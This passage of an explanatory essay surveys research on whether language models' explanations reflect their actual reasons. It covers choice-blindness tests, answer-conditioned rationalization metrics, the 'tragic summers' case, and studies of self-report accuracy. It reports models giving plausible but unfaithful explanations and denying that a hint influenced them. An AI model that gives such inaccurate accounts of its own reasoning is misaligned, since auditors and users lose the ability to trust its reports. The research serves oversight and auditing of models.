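In a related design, a user tells a model that it made a different choice from the one it actually made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 15 models chose between pairs of chatbot responses, and a user then congratulated them on preferring the response they had rejected. Psychologists call people's failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. Here the original answer stayed in the conversation, so a model could catch the switch by rereading its own words. The design therefore tests whether the model checks the record, and catching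 the switch wouldn't show that it knew why it had made the original choice. In another version, the user described the choice correctly but pressed the model to reconsider, which helps to separate blindness from a tendency to give in.

A gentler option is to give the model the answer it would have chosen anyway. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* to find out whether a model that answers correctly has made up fragile reasoning to fit its answer.

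### Reasoning written from a visible answer

Developers often give a model a question and its answer and ask for the reasoning that connects them, usually to make training data. This resembles a large-scale forced-action test. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such reasoning depends on the answer. In its main analysis, one Qwen model supplied the answers and a smaller one wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning could not describe how the model that wrote it had reached the answer.

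They measured three kinds of dependence. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the reasoning, which has n tokens.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier each token of the reasoning is to predict when the answer is visible:

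(1/n) Σ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)].

H is the entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one token has nearly all the probability. A large gap means the answer guides the writing at every step, even if the answer never appears in the text.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how far the finished reasoning gives away the answer:

(ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)) / (−ℓ(A | Q)),

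where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If it rises from −2 without the reasoning to −0.5 with it, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The researchers limit the score to between 0 and 1.

They then tried to reduce the dependence, first by telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. These are average scores, scaled against reference texts, with lower scores meaning less dependence:

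| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Wrote an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but made the writing depend more on the answer from token to token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it. They didn't test whether the model was monitoring for the answer, so this is only an analogy. The scores are a good reason not to judge an explanation by its style, because text that seems to work its way towards a conclusion may depend on that conclusion more than text that states it openly.

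An explanation can score high and still be accurate, because an accurate explanation depends on the action. An accurate explanation of a refund, for example, should differ from one of a replacement. The three measures show whether the model could have written similar text without access to the answer. Checking the explanation against the causes of the action requires an experiment, such as the word-insertion test.

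Training a model on reasoning written to fit a known answer can also make it worse at finding answers. After training on the ordinary version of this reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. With the researchers' best method, the score fell to 44.2%. Part of the drop came from the training questions, which included little mathematics at that level. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports harm from training on reasoning written from a known answer.

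### True statements that were not the model's reasons

An explanation can be factually correct and still misrepresent why the model gave its answer. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B had to say which of two sentences defied common sense. One said that the weather in summer is always rainy, and the other that it is always cold. The model chose the rainy one, with a probability of 69.4%. When the researchers changed "summers" to "tragic summers" in that sentence, the model correctly chose the cold one with near certainty. It then explained that summers are typically warm, not cold. A fact-checker would accept both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation doesn't mention "tragic", the word that changed the model's choice.

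An explanation can also be accurate about why the agent acted but wrong about the facts. This would happen if the shop's agent issued a refund because it mistakenly believed that the law required one within an hour, and then gave that as its reason.

| | True about the world | False about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the cause of the action | The mug was broken, and that caused the refund | The agent acted on a false belief about the law and says so |
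| Doesn't describe the cause | The mug was broken, but the agent refunds every order under £20 | The mug was intact, and the agent refunds every order under £20 |

In the bottom row, the agent gives the mug's condition as its reason in both cases, but fact-checking would catch only the case on the right.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a 2026 study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether models' explanations were correct about the world. The researchers gave models questions that require several facts, along with the correct answers, and asked why the answers were right. They compared the explanations with reference reasoning for each question. The explanations often didn't match, even on questions the model could answer correctly by itself. Many left out key facts, used faulty reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence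 helped substantially on one set of questions but less consistently on the other.

A model may know an answer and still fail to give a sound argument for it. A flawed argument doesn't show that the model misdescribed its processing, because the model might have reached the right answer by the same faulty path it described.

### Whether models can report their own causes

To check whether a model's report of its own reasons is accurate, researchers need to know the reasons independently. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, arranged this by training preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of choice, such as between two flats. Each character gave random weights, from −100 to 100, to five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. With w_i as the weight of attribute i and v_i as its value, the character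 chose the option with the higher total

Σ w_i v_i.

The models learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights each model was actually using from thousands of new choices, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. These are the correlations between the reported weights and those the trained models used:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
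|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row comes from characters whose weights were not in the reporting examples, so the models had learned something general about reporting. The training also improved their reports about preferences they had before the experiment.

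This is good evidence that models can give partly accurate reports. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from a visible choice, because the researchers asked for the weights without letting them state a decision. But the reports describe a general policy, and a model can know its usual policy without knowing what decided a particular case. Learning the choices may also have separately taught the models how to describe each character. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting.

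Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested reports about single answers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and ran each question again without the hint to see whether its answer changed. They then asked models to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. A prediction counted only if it was completely right:

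| Model making the prediction | Completely right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict Qwen3-8B | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to predict the original Qwen3-8B | 83.4% |

Without training on experimental results, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, when it did in about half. An auditor who asked this model about a hint that had influenced it would usually get a false denial. A fairly small amount of training made the predictions far better.

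Qwen3-8B also predicted its own behaviour much better than Llama did after the same kind of training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, a model's ability to use information about itself that other models lack. However, the predictions came from a retrained copy, which was describing the model as it was before retraining. The copy might also have worked out what it would answer with and without the hint and compared the two, which would make its report accurate without any record of the original decision. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes uses, people must check such reports against more rigorous methods.

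Their comparison with a second model would also be useful for action-first explanations. Suppose an experimenter inserts words into complaints and records how the shop agent's actions and explanations change. A different model of similar ability, which cannot read the agent's internal states, then receives each complaint and the agent's action and explains why the agent acted that way. If its explanations have the same phi-CCT as the agent's, a reader learns no more about the inserted words from the agent's explanations than from an outsider's guess. If the agent scores clearly higher, it is using something the outsider lacks, which could be its stored record of the choice or its ability to make the same choice again.
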